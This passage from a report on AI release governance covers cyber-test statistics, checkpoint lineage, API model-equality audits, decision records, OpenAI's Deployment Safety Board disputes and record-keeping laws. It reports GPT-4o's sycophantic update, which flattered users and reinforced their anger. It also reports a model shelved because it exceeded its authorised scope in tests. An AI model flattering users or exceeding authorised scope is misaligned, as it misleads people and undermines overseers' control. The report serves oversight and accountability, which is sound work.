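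or about 8.3 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −10 to +23 points, so checkpoint 9 could be considerably worse at hacking than checkpoint 7 or very much better. A model with a true pass rate of 31% would pass 15 or more of 40 independent runs about 23% of the time.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 40 new runs. Had the company made the full five attempts per task and again scored 37.5%, the standard error would have been 4.7 points, which is still too large to establish a gap of 6.5. The number of runs it needs for each checkpoint is approximately

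*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.31 × 0.69 + 0.375 × 0.625) / 0.065² ≈ 830

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. That is about 21 attempts at each task with each checkpoint. The company may need fewer if it compares the checkpoints task by task, because both face the same 40 tasks and differences in difficulty partly cancel out.

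The company can't conclude that the checkpoints are equally capable just because the retest failed to show a difference. It also can't reasonably ignore the threshold by attributing the new score to chance. Its plan compares the score itself with 35%, and it accepted 31.0% on that basis even though the interval around that score reached above 35%. It can reasonably run more attempts, but it should fix the number in advance, because a company that keeps testing until the score drops below 35% is likely to get such a score eventually.

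### Near-final checkpoints in OpenAI's system cards

In the original o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the evaluations covered the full family of o1 models and that exact figures for the production model might vary slightly. On 19 December, two weeks after release, it added a section to the online card that named two checkpoints. It had tested the release version for disallowed content, jailbreaks and other everyday safety problems. External red teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the preparedness evaluations for the most dangerous capabilities used a near-final checkpoint. The page is still dated 5 December, and only a footnote gives the date of the added section.

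The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that the tests reported in the card were largely not run on the model OpenAI released. He also thought that o1's scores on many of the preparedness tests were too low to take seriously, even for a weaker earlier checkpoint.

OpenAI argued in the added section, and Heidecke later told CNBC, that the changes didn't require new tests. The section describes them as improvements in following formats and instructions, with the same base model. A lineage table should include this kind of written judgement, but OpenAI didn't support it with a comparison of the two checkpoints' scores. Better instruction following could plausibly affect the results of a cyber test, since a model that sticks to the required format will waste fewer attempts on malformed commands.

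The next card, OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* (January 2025), was more precise. It lists the near-final and launched checkpoints and identifies the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human judges as the results that came from the near-final one. OpenAI judged that the resulting risk recommendations remained valid for the release. All the other evaluations used the final model, so readers can see which findings depend on that judgement.

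The o3 and o4-mini card is less clear in places. Red teamers who looked for problems with images received several checkpoints of each model over time, and OpenAI pooled their results, so nobody can assign a result to a particular checkpoint. METR tested earlier checkpoints of both models, although OpenAI also gave outside assessors the final launch candidates.

Companies have a good practical reason to test before a model is final. METR's work on those two models took 15 days, and red teamers can't repeat weeks of work after every small change. A company that restarted every test whenever it adjusted the weights might never finish. Automated tests are much easier to repeat on the final checkpoint, and if the company reruns them, it only has to justify carrying over the results of tests that needed people.

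OpenAI says it does roughly this. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had released the same version of their flagship model that went through the final round of safety evaluations. Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI answered yes, but OpenAI explained that it had run its evaluations on an earlier checkpoint and confirmed the automated results on the final one. That is better than no check, but it is hard to reconcile with a plain "yes", and it leaves out the human tests. The value of the confirmation also depends on the number of runs. A repeat as small as the invented company's could easily miss a change of ten points.

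### The Llama 4 Maverick variant

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of a model called Llama 4 Maverick. A different version of Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. That version was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Meta had customised it to appeal to human voters.

LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The two versions differed less than the 30-place gap suggests, because neighbouring models' scores are often very close. Even so, the variant tested earlier wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, and it fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style.

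In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that it was changing its policies to prevent similar confusion and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. In Meta's defence, the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and the model's name included the word "Experimental". Meta told reporters that it tried out many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

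*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 43 private models that Meta was testing on the site at the time, 27 on the overall leaderboard and 16 on the vision leaderboard. If a developer tests many variants and publishes only the best score, some of that score is luck, so a lineage table should also list the variants it tested but did not release.

Users also complained that the downloadable Maverick performed unevenly on different services. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed this on services that were still adjusting their software. His explanation is plausible, but uneven performance is a separate problem from LMArena having ranked a different model. If Meta had published a hash of the ranked variant's weights next to its score, anyone with the downloaded files could have discovered that mismatch, but the hash would not have helped them check how well each service ran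 the downloadable model.

LMArena measures popularity, so the mix-up mostly affected Meta's reputation. In a safety evaluation, a company could mistakenly test a variant trained to be cautious and release one that isn't.

### Testing from outside whether two interfaces serve the same model

An outsider can't hash weights that stay on a company's servers, but she can compare two models' answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even identical models will often answer the same question differently. She therefore has to collect many answers from each model and compare the two sets.

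Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted reference copy of the model, and counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token, or piece of text, in the same position. If *k*(*a*, *b*) is that count for answers *a* and *b*, the distance between the two sources is

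*D* = average *k* within the reference + average *k* within the API − 2 × average *k* between them

Suppose two answers from the reference match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the API also match at 12, and an answer from the reference and one from the API match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the same model produced both sets of answers, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. The auditor can estimate how large a distance chance could produce by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating the distance each time. She flags the API if the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

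In the main simulations, the researchers used 25 prompts made from snippets of Wikipedia and collected an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 in total, from each source. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected quantized or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were ordinary prose.

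Gao and colleagues then tested 31 API endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They allowed for either 16-bit or 32-bit weights and lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%. The test flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the flagged endpoints were as far from Meta's weights as an entirely different model would be. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

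An outsider has no reference copy of a closed model such as o1, but she can save a few hundred answers on release day and compare them with later ones to find out whether the model has changed. If the invented company supplied answers from checkpoint 7, she could also compare those with answers from the public product. The test would very probably find a difference, because it can detect even a little fine-tuning. But she would not learn whether checkpoint 9 was better at hacking. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

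Later studies have found the test less reliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test's power to detect quantization in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model, even with a reputable provider, because companies run models on different software. An auditor could therefore accuse an honest provider.

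*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual audit prompts and send only those to the real model. The paper's test takes one answer per prompt from the API and checks where it ranks among many answers from a local copy of the real model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. *DiFR* (2025) reports that the test usually uses 100 local answers per prompt. The test works only for models with public weights, because the auditor needs to run the model herself.

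The provider could also swap the model for only some requests. If it answers one request in ten with a cheaper model, an auditor who sends 200 requests gets only about 20 answers from the substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that rival tests cannot detect this once they are adjusted to tolerate legitimate differences in settings. A changed setting shifts all the answers together, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that remain unusual for the claimed model even after correcting for that shift. The paper's own method therefore makes this correction first and then counts the unusual answers that remain.

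*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) examines model swaps in the middle of a conversation, when the substitute receives the real model's earlier replies. One of its tests gives the official model the same conversation history and compares its replies with those from the service being checked. The test caught 81% of swaps involving closed models and at least 90% of those involving models run locally, but it also wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest cases. An auditor would therefore need to repeat the test before accusing a service of swapping models.

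## Recording why a model was released or held back

The invented company should test checkpoint 9, according to its lineage table. If it releases the model without that test, somebody has accepted a risk. People will later ask who accepted it, what they knew at the time and why they thought it was reasonable, and the company needs a decision record to answer them.

### What the record contains

The record should give the exact configuration, copied from the lineage table with its hashes and version numbers, because "We approved the new model" could mean either checkpoint, with or without the filter. It should also state who will get access. Each expansion of access is a new release decision and should have its own record. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a hospital group whose leaders approve a note-writing assistant for a limited rollout in adult primary care. Months later, the safety office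 notices delays in following up abnormal test results. To investigate, it needs the approvals for both the first rollout and the later expansion to more clinicians.

The evidence entry should list only the documents that existed on the day of the decision, with the date and version of each, and mark the ones the decision-makers read. Anything that arrives later goes into a new entry. Otherwise, after an accident, a warning that came a week after the release may look like one the company ignored.

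The record needs to include the version of the policy that the threshold came from, because policies change. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under it. Oren Etzioni, former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought the company could reasonably deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service. Because of the revision, a finding of "no High capabilities" covered persuasion in a decision from 2024 but not in one from the summer of 2025.

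Ojewale and colleagues want approvals, waivers and attestations to be recorded as separate entries, with their reasons and scope, rather than left in email threads. A waiver is permission to depart from a rule in a particular case, and an attestation is a signed statement that something is true. A waiver should have an end date, or an exception for one launch can become normal practice.

The record should also state who had the power to decide and who approved the decision. If the policy gives the decision to the chief executive but a product manager signs, the approval is not valid. Finally, the record should list the events that would reopen the decision. A condition such as "if new risks emerge" is too vague, because nobody can tell when it has been met.

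Here is a decision record for the invented company.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release to existing business customers on 30 March. Wider access needs a new decision |
| Configuration | Checkpoint 9 (hash c41e…) at 8 bits per weight; product prompt, version 12; cyber filter, version 2.1; command line, Python and web search |
| Evidence read | Cyber test of checkpoint 7, accepted 13 March; lineage table, 24 March; test of the cyber filter, 25 March. Nobody has run the cyber test on checkpoint 9 |
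| Threshold | 35% of runs, compared with the score itself; safety policy, version 4 |
| Finding | Checkpoint 7 passed 62 of 200 runs (31.0%), below the threshold. The 95% interval is 24.6% to 37.4% if the runs are independent and wider if they are not, so the true pass rate may be above 35% |
| Reasons | The filter blocks most of the requests in its own test. The company knows these customers and can cut off access within an hour. Waiting for a new test would miss a date promised to them |
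| Waiver | The policy requires a new test when the lineage table calls for one. Waived until 17 April, for this release only |
| Conditions | The filter stays on. The team tests checkpoint 9, with web search, on all 40 tasks with five attempts each by 17 April |
| Dissent | Head of cyber testing: "We should wait. The extra programming training and web search could each add more than the four points we have to spare." Reply: the risk is acceptable for three weeks with known customers |
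| Authority and approval | The policy gives the decision to the chief executive, on the advice of a safety committee. The committee voted 4 to 1 for release on 26 March. The chief executive approved it on 27 March |
| Reopen if | Checkpoint 9 passes 70 or more of 200 runs; the new test is not finished by 17 April; someone gets past the filter; or anyone finds that a run in March reached the internet |

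Shortening the finding to "below the threshold" is accurate under the company's rule, but it leaves out how weak the evidence is. If checkpoint 7's true pass rate were exactly 35%, 200 independent runs would still produce 62 passes or fewer about 13% of the time. The chief executive may reasonably accept that chance, but the record should show that she knew about it.

The promised date belongs in the record too. If the company left it out, a reader would think that the filter and the choice of customers were the only reasons for the decision, and would not know to ask whether the company would have waited without a deadline.

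Suppose an auditor finds in May that nobody tested checkpoint 9. Without the decision record, she could report only that the test was missing, not that the company had promised it by 17 April, missed the date and left the model on sale when its own conditions required it to reconsider.

### Who approves a release at three companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides whether to follow them. Under the April 2025 framework, the leadership's decision includes accepting any remaining risk, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI also committed to documenting the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, with some limits for highly sensitive material. These commitments cover the group's reasoning more clearly than the leadership's, though later readers will most want the leadership's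 reasons if it rejects the group's advice. The revision under way in August 2026 may have changed these rules.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigned the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which set out its case about the risks of its models. It also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A decision to continue could therefore depend on a judgement about other companies' progress, so the record needs to include the evidence for that judgement, the test results, and the name of the person who accepted the risk.

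Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company reviews this case before an external launch, and in September 2025 it extended the reviews to large internal deployments. Under the framework's February 2025 version, one or more of three councils within Google DeepMind and Google might approve the response to a dangerous capability. This lets the company send each case to the right people, but only a record of each decision can show which councils met and what they approved.

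### OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran a Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new OpenAI models before release. Former OpenAI directors and executives later publicly disagreed with Sam Altman, the chief executive, about what the safety board had approved and which models it had to review.

Much of the published story comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes her account as a book excerpt based on insiders' recollections. According to the summary in TBPN Digest (2025), Altman claimed in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "controversial enhancements" to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of OpenAI's directors, asked for documentation and learned that only one had been approved. The blogger thezvi reports the same numbers in *OpenAI #12*. Both sources retell Hagey's account,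 so their agreement confirms what she wrote but adds no independent evidence that the events happened.

If there are no documents, the joint board may never have approved the other two enhancements, or it may have approved them in a meeting without anyone writing it down. According to both summaries of Hagey's account, approval was missing. If the joint board had kept a numbered list of its decisions, Toner could have checked in minutes whether it had approved them.

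Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated the model. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, discussed the test in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but thought OpenAI needed reliable safety processes in place as the technology became more powerful. TechCrunch describes the deployment as one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023.

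The accounts differ on who was responsible. TechCrunch and TBPN Digest describe a launch by Microsoft, while thezvi writes that Altman allowed it and did not tell OpenAI's directors about the breach. The failure would be quite different depending on whether Microsoft acted alone, with OpenAI's permission, or in the belief that a small test needed no review.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, was about whether it needed the board's approval at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, later testified under oath by video that Altman had told her the legal department had exempted a new model from review. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, recounts that a lawyer asked her whether Altman was telling the truth. She answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). In thezvi's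 summary of Hagey, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's head lawyer denied having said it was exempt. Although the blogger is very critical of Altman, he thinks the decision to skip the review was "not crazy". He objects to the alleged lie about the lawyer's opinion.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also asked David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. Schizer was there to give an opinion on how serious the conduct would be, and Molo still had to prove that it had happened.

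"I was not trying to deceive the Board," Altman testified, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and he attributed the breakdown to misunderstandings. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Molo put the directors' accusations to him, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of them. He also told the court that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

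Other evidence favours OpenAI. An outside law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal concluded that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, according to the published summary quoted by Fortune (2024). Khaleej Times reported that Murati had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, even though she accused him of deception. Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 of its staff worked on safety, but he joined the board in August 2024, after the disputed events. The law firm's conclusion concerns the directors' motives, so it does not establish whether the safety board approved the three enhancements or whether GPT-4 Turbo was exempt.

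The court did not settle these questions either. Musk had sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that he had filed his claims after the time limits of two to three years had passed. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, KTVU reported. Musk said he would appeal. The judge dismissed the claims because they were filed too late, so the verdict is not a finding on whether OpenAI followed its review process.

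Good decision records would have settled several of these facts. An entry for each of the three enhancements would show whether the safety board had approved it, when, and with what conditions. For the India test, the record would identify the version of GPT-4, the planned users and whoever allowed the test to begin. It would also need to include the joint board's terms, to show whether a limited test by Microsoft counted as a deployment. A signed waiver for GPT-4 Turbo would show who had exempted the model and why. If the safety board's rules required every exemption to be in writing, the lack of a waiver would be strong evidence that nobody had exempted the model.

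The records could not show whether Altman lied or had misunderstood a conversation, and an approval would not prove that a model was safe. According to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the methods were that rough, a reader would need to know what the board had examined before giving much weight to its approval.

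### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update shows that a company can run many tests, hear a warning and still release a faulty model. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. Users soon found that it flattered them. It could also reinforce their doubts and anger or encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

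OpenAI had run automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour, along with its usual safety evaluations. Experts had also tried the model by hand, in what staff called "vibe checks". In a small A/B test, OpenAI compared the reactions of users who received the new version with those of users who kept the old one. The automated results looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

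Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). OpenAI had discussed that risk internally for some time, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked it. The company therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against testers' concerns that it had not measured. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

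In the first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, it explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people can prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The invented company could miss a similar problem if nobody judged the rows of its lineage table together.

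OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Within a few days, users could have used the old model, the new one, and the new one with a different prompt. Anyone investigating a harmful conversation from that weekend would need to know when OpenAI made each change.

OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release. Testers' impressions can now count against a launch even when the A/B results look good. The company also planned evaluations for sycophancy, an optional trial phase for users to give early feedback, and clearer announcements of updates and their known limitations.

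These posts are unusually frank, but OpenAI wrote them after it knew the outcome, so "slightly off" may be milder or sharper than what the testers wrote before the launch. OpenAI attributes the decision to "we", so readers can't tell who weighed the testers' comments against the user data. A decision record would have preserved the testers' own words, the number who objected and the reply they received. It might not have prevented the release, but someone would have had to explain why a favourable A/B test was enough to set aside a concern about tone.

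The new rule also makes records more important. If a tester's impression can block a launch, the tester needs to describe examples, and whoever decides needs to state why those examples are or aren't enough to block it. Otherwise, a model's release may depend on which tester speaks most forcefully in a meeting.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies have less incentive to explain why they held a model back than why they released one, because customers never use a model that is held back. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, having planned it for October. The reported reason was that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

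That reason concerns the model's behaviour, which a score for hacking ability could not have revealed. A model that is very good at breaking into networks may attack only the ones it is told to, and a mediocre one may break into others. "Did not reliably" is also imprecise. It fits both a model that exceeded its authority in one run out of 1,000 and one that did so in every third run, and the right response might be different for each.

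The decision record for a model held back should therefore include the tests, the number of runs in which the model exceeded its authority, what it did in those runs and the limit OpenAI was willing to accept. It should also specify whether "shelved" means that the company intends to retrain the model, add restrictions around it or abandon it. Finally, it should include the condition for reopening the decision. Without that, readers comparing a successor's results with the ones that stopped this release could not tell whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or relaxed its standard.

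A developer may decide against releasing a model publicly but still let employees use it. The record should therefore cover internal use separately, including which tools the model can access.

### Candid records and lawsuits

Company lawyers have a serious objection to keeping such records, because the other side in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents. A sentence such as "waiting would miss a date promised to customers" could look terrible after an accident. Staff who know this may write less, or write every entry with a judge in mind. The company would then have a long record that includes "all concerns were addressed" but doesn't describe the concerns.

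Private writing can be used against its author in court, as it was in the Musk trial. Musk's lawyers presented entries from the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, including one in which he considered how he might reach a billion dollars. They used it to argue that he had put his own enrichment ahead of the charity's mission. Brockman said he wanted fair compensation and that no money from the nonprofit was paying for employees' stakes.

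Most of the documents that caused trouble for OpenAI's executives, including the journal, were informal. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, collected dozens of examples of Altman's alleged misconduct, largely supported by screenshots from Murati's Slack channel, according to thezvi's summary of Hagey. A company that writes no decision records will still produce messages, emails and diaries that its opponents can quote, and it may have no better document to answer them with. A dated waiver for GPT-4 Turbo, if one had existed, would have helped OpenAI more than anyone.

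Legal privilege can protect some candid writing. In the United States, it generally covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The Supreme Court made clear in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that it does not cover the underlying facts. The invented company can keep its lawyer's opinion on its liability confidential, but copying her into an email doesn't make the 31.0% score privileged.

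The company should therefore keep facts and legal advice in separate documents. The decision record would contain the configuration, scores, reasons, dissent and approvals, in language the company is prepared to defend. The company would put questions about what might happen if the decision went wrong in a separate memo to the lawyer. This also makes the record easier to share with an outside evaluator, because nobody has to remove the legal advice first.

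Keeping legal advice separate is harder when the advice is itself a reason for the release, as Altman allegedly claimed for GPT-4 Turbo. If a company defends a decision by citing its lawyers' advice, it may lose the right to keep that advice confidential. It is safer for an executive who can grant an exemption to sign it and give the reasons as her own. She can consult a lawyer first, but she cannot later attribute the decision to a conversation that the lawyer remembers differently.

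Dissenters also need protection within the company, since an employee may worry more about her manager than about a court. In thezvi's summary, Altman responded to Murati's criticisms by bringing the head of human resources to their private meetings, until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. That account may or may not be fair to Altman, but an executive treated that way would be unlikely to volunteer a written objection. Dissenters should be able to write entries that the approver can't edit, send them to the board without a manager's permission, and see the reply.

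California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects some employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law, but it often won't cover a disagreement about whether a result of 31.0% is low enough. The company therefore needs its own rules to protect ordinary dissent, and staff will judge those rules by how it treats the first person who uses them.

Candid records still create legal risk. If someone used checkpoint 9 to break into a hospital's network, the first paragraph of the complaint would probably include the head of cyber testing's objection and the chief executive's reply, which the company would have to defend. The company can reduce that risk by keeping entries short and specific, and by leaving out speculation about guilt or liability. It should keep the objection, because the next person to decide on a release needs to know that someone who understood the test thought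 it was too weak.

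## What must be kept by law, and for how long

Whether a company can legally delete candid records after a few months depends on where it sells the model, how large the company is, and whether anyone is likely to sue. The EU's rules come closest to requiring a full evaluation record. The American state laws mostly require developers to publish documents and set few rules about keeping the supporting evidence.

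### The EU's ten-year rule

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Article 53 requires providers to write technical documentation that includes the model's evaluation results, keep it up to date, and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, document adversarial testing and keep track of serious incidents. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, which for models with systemic risk includes a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, criteria, metrics and results.

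Neither article sets a retention period for the provider. But a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, and Article 54 requires the representative to keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. A copy of an American developer's documentation therefore has to be kept that long even if the developer makes no further commitments.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* is more specific. The Code is voluntary, and signing it helps a company demonstrate compliance with the Act without proving it conclusively. Measure 10.1 commits signatories to keeping four detailed descriptions:

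- the model's architecture
- how the model fits into AI systems, as far as the signatory knows
- the evaluations, including their strategies and results
- the safety mitigations

Signatories must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Updating a document doesn't restart the period, so signatories must keep a description written at the nine-year mark for only one more year. The minimum period can end while customers are still using the model.

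Under Measure 10.1, signatories also commit to "keep track of" the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, and their justifications for relying on particular practices. This commitment follows the ten-year rule but doesn't specify a retention period. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a ten-year duty to retain detailed records of safety and risk management activities, which is broader than the measure's wording. The narrower reading, that the ten-year rule doesn't cover these records, seems more natural, but a cautious company would keep its decision records for ten years anyway.

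The Code's glossary doesn't define "key decision". A decision to release a model surely counts. Excluding five faulty tasks might count too, if it moves a score across the threshold. Signatories don't have to keep this information in one place and can compile it when the AI Office asks. A company could therefore rely on scattered emails, but someone may have deleted some of them before the request arrives.

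A detailed description of a test contains much less information than its transcripts. Measure 7.3 of the Code partly makes up for this by requiring a signatory's report to the AI Office to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can later ask for more samples. A company that has deleted its transcripts couldn't comply, but the measure sets no retention period for them.

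Signatories keep incident records for a separate period of at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. The records must cover the chain of events, the model involved, and the inputs and outputs that contributed to the harm. The Code warns that this information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so companies need to start recording before one occurs.

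Under the Code's transparency chapter, signatories keep earlier versions of their model documentation for at least ten years after release, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*. These versions help show what a document contained on release day.

### California's five-year rule

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They can publish these summaries in a system card.

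A developer can redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then explain the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law sets no start date for the five years, but the date of publication is the obvious choice.

This is the law's only retention period, and it covers only information that the developer redacted from a published document. If the invented company publishes one line about its cyber test and redacts nothing, the rule doesn't require it to keep anything. A company that publishes a detailed report with the dangerous parts redacted has to keep more information than a company that writes almost nothing.

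The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. Losing the unredacted text isn't a listed violation, although the attorney general might argue that the redacted document was no longer compliant.

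The framework could matter more for record-keeping than the five-year rule. If a company promises in it to document every release decision, breaking that promise violates the law. OpenAI's commitment to document the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning would be enforceable in this way if it were part of the framework the company publishes under the law. The risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. They can weaken an existing promise, but they must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

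### What New York removed

New York's legislature originally passed a much stronger rule about test records. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required large developers to record their tests and results "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers had to keep these records, the unredacted safety protocol and the dates of its revisions for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. The attorney general could ask to see the protocol.

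For the invented cyber test, that rule would have covered the tasks, prompts, budget, harness and grading method. It might not have covered all 200 transcripts, because another evaluator can repeat a procedure without seeing every earlier run.

New York later dropped the replication rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned the Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) replaces the original article with a new one. Developers must still publish summaries of their assessments and results, and a framework that describes in detail how they handle risk. The only retention rule left is California's, which requires developers to keep unredacted information for five years. The maximum penalty fell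 from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations under the Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The Act's examples of these requirements include information about incidents and the transmission of frameworks, but not test records. The office might try to restore part of the replication rule, but developers could object that a duty to keep records is not a duty to report or publish them.

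### What Illinois auditors will need to see

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

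The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, published reports and public statements. The audit report must explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. It must also describe the audit's method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed.

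The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, but doesn't list them. The developer's duties suggest what they are. A framework has to cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments before a release, and the developer has to follow that framework. To check this, the auditor will need decision records, the evidence the decision-makers read, and any waivers. Developers also can't make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor will need to compare the system card with the evaluation records. At the invented company, the auditor would need the lineage table to see that "31.0%, below the threshold" described checkpoint 7 and not the released model. The company could respond that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, which the Act accepts as a defence.

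The audit rules don't require the developer to keep these materials until the auditor arrives. They require it to keep only the unredacted audit report, "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Because the text refers to "a" frontier model, a company that always has one deployed might have to keep every audit report indefinitely. The developer can also stop the auditor from copying or removing material. If the developer later deletes the originals, the audit report may be the only remaining evidence of what they contained.

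The state attorney general enforces the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

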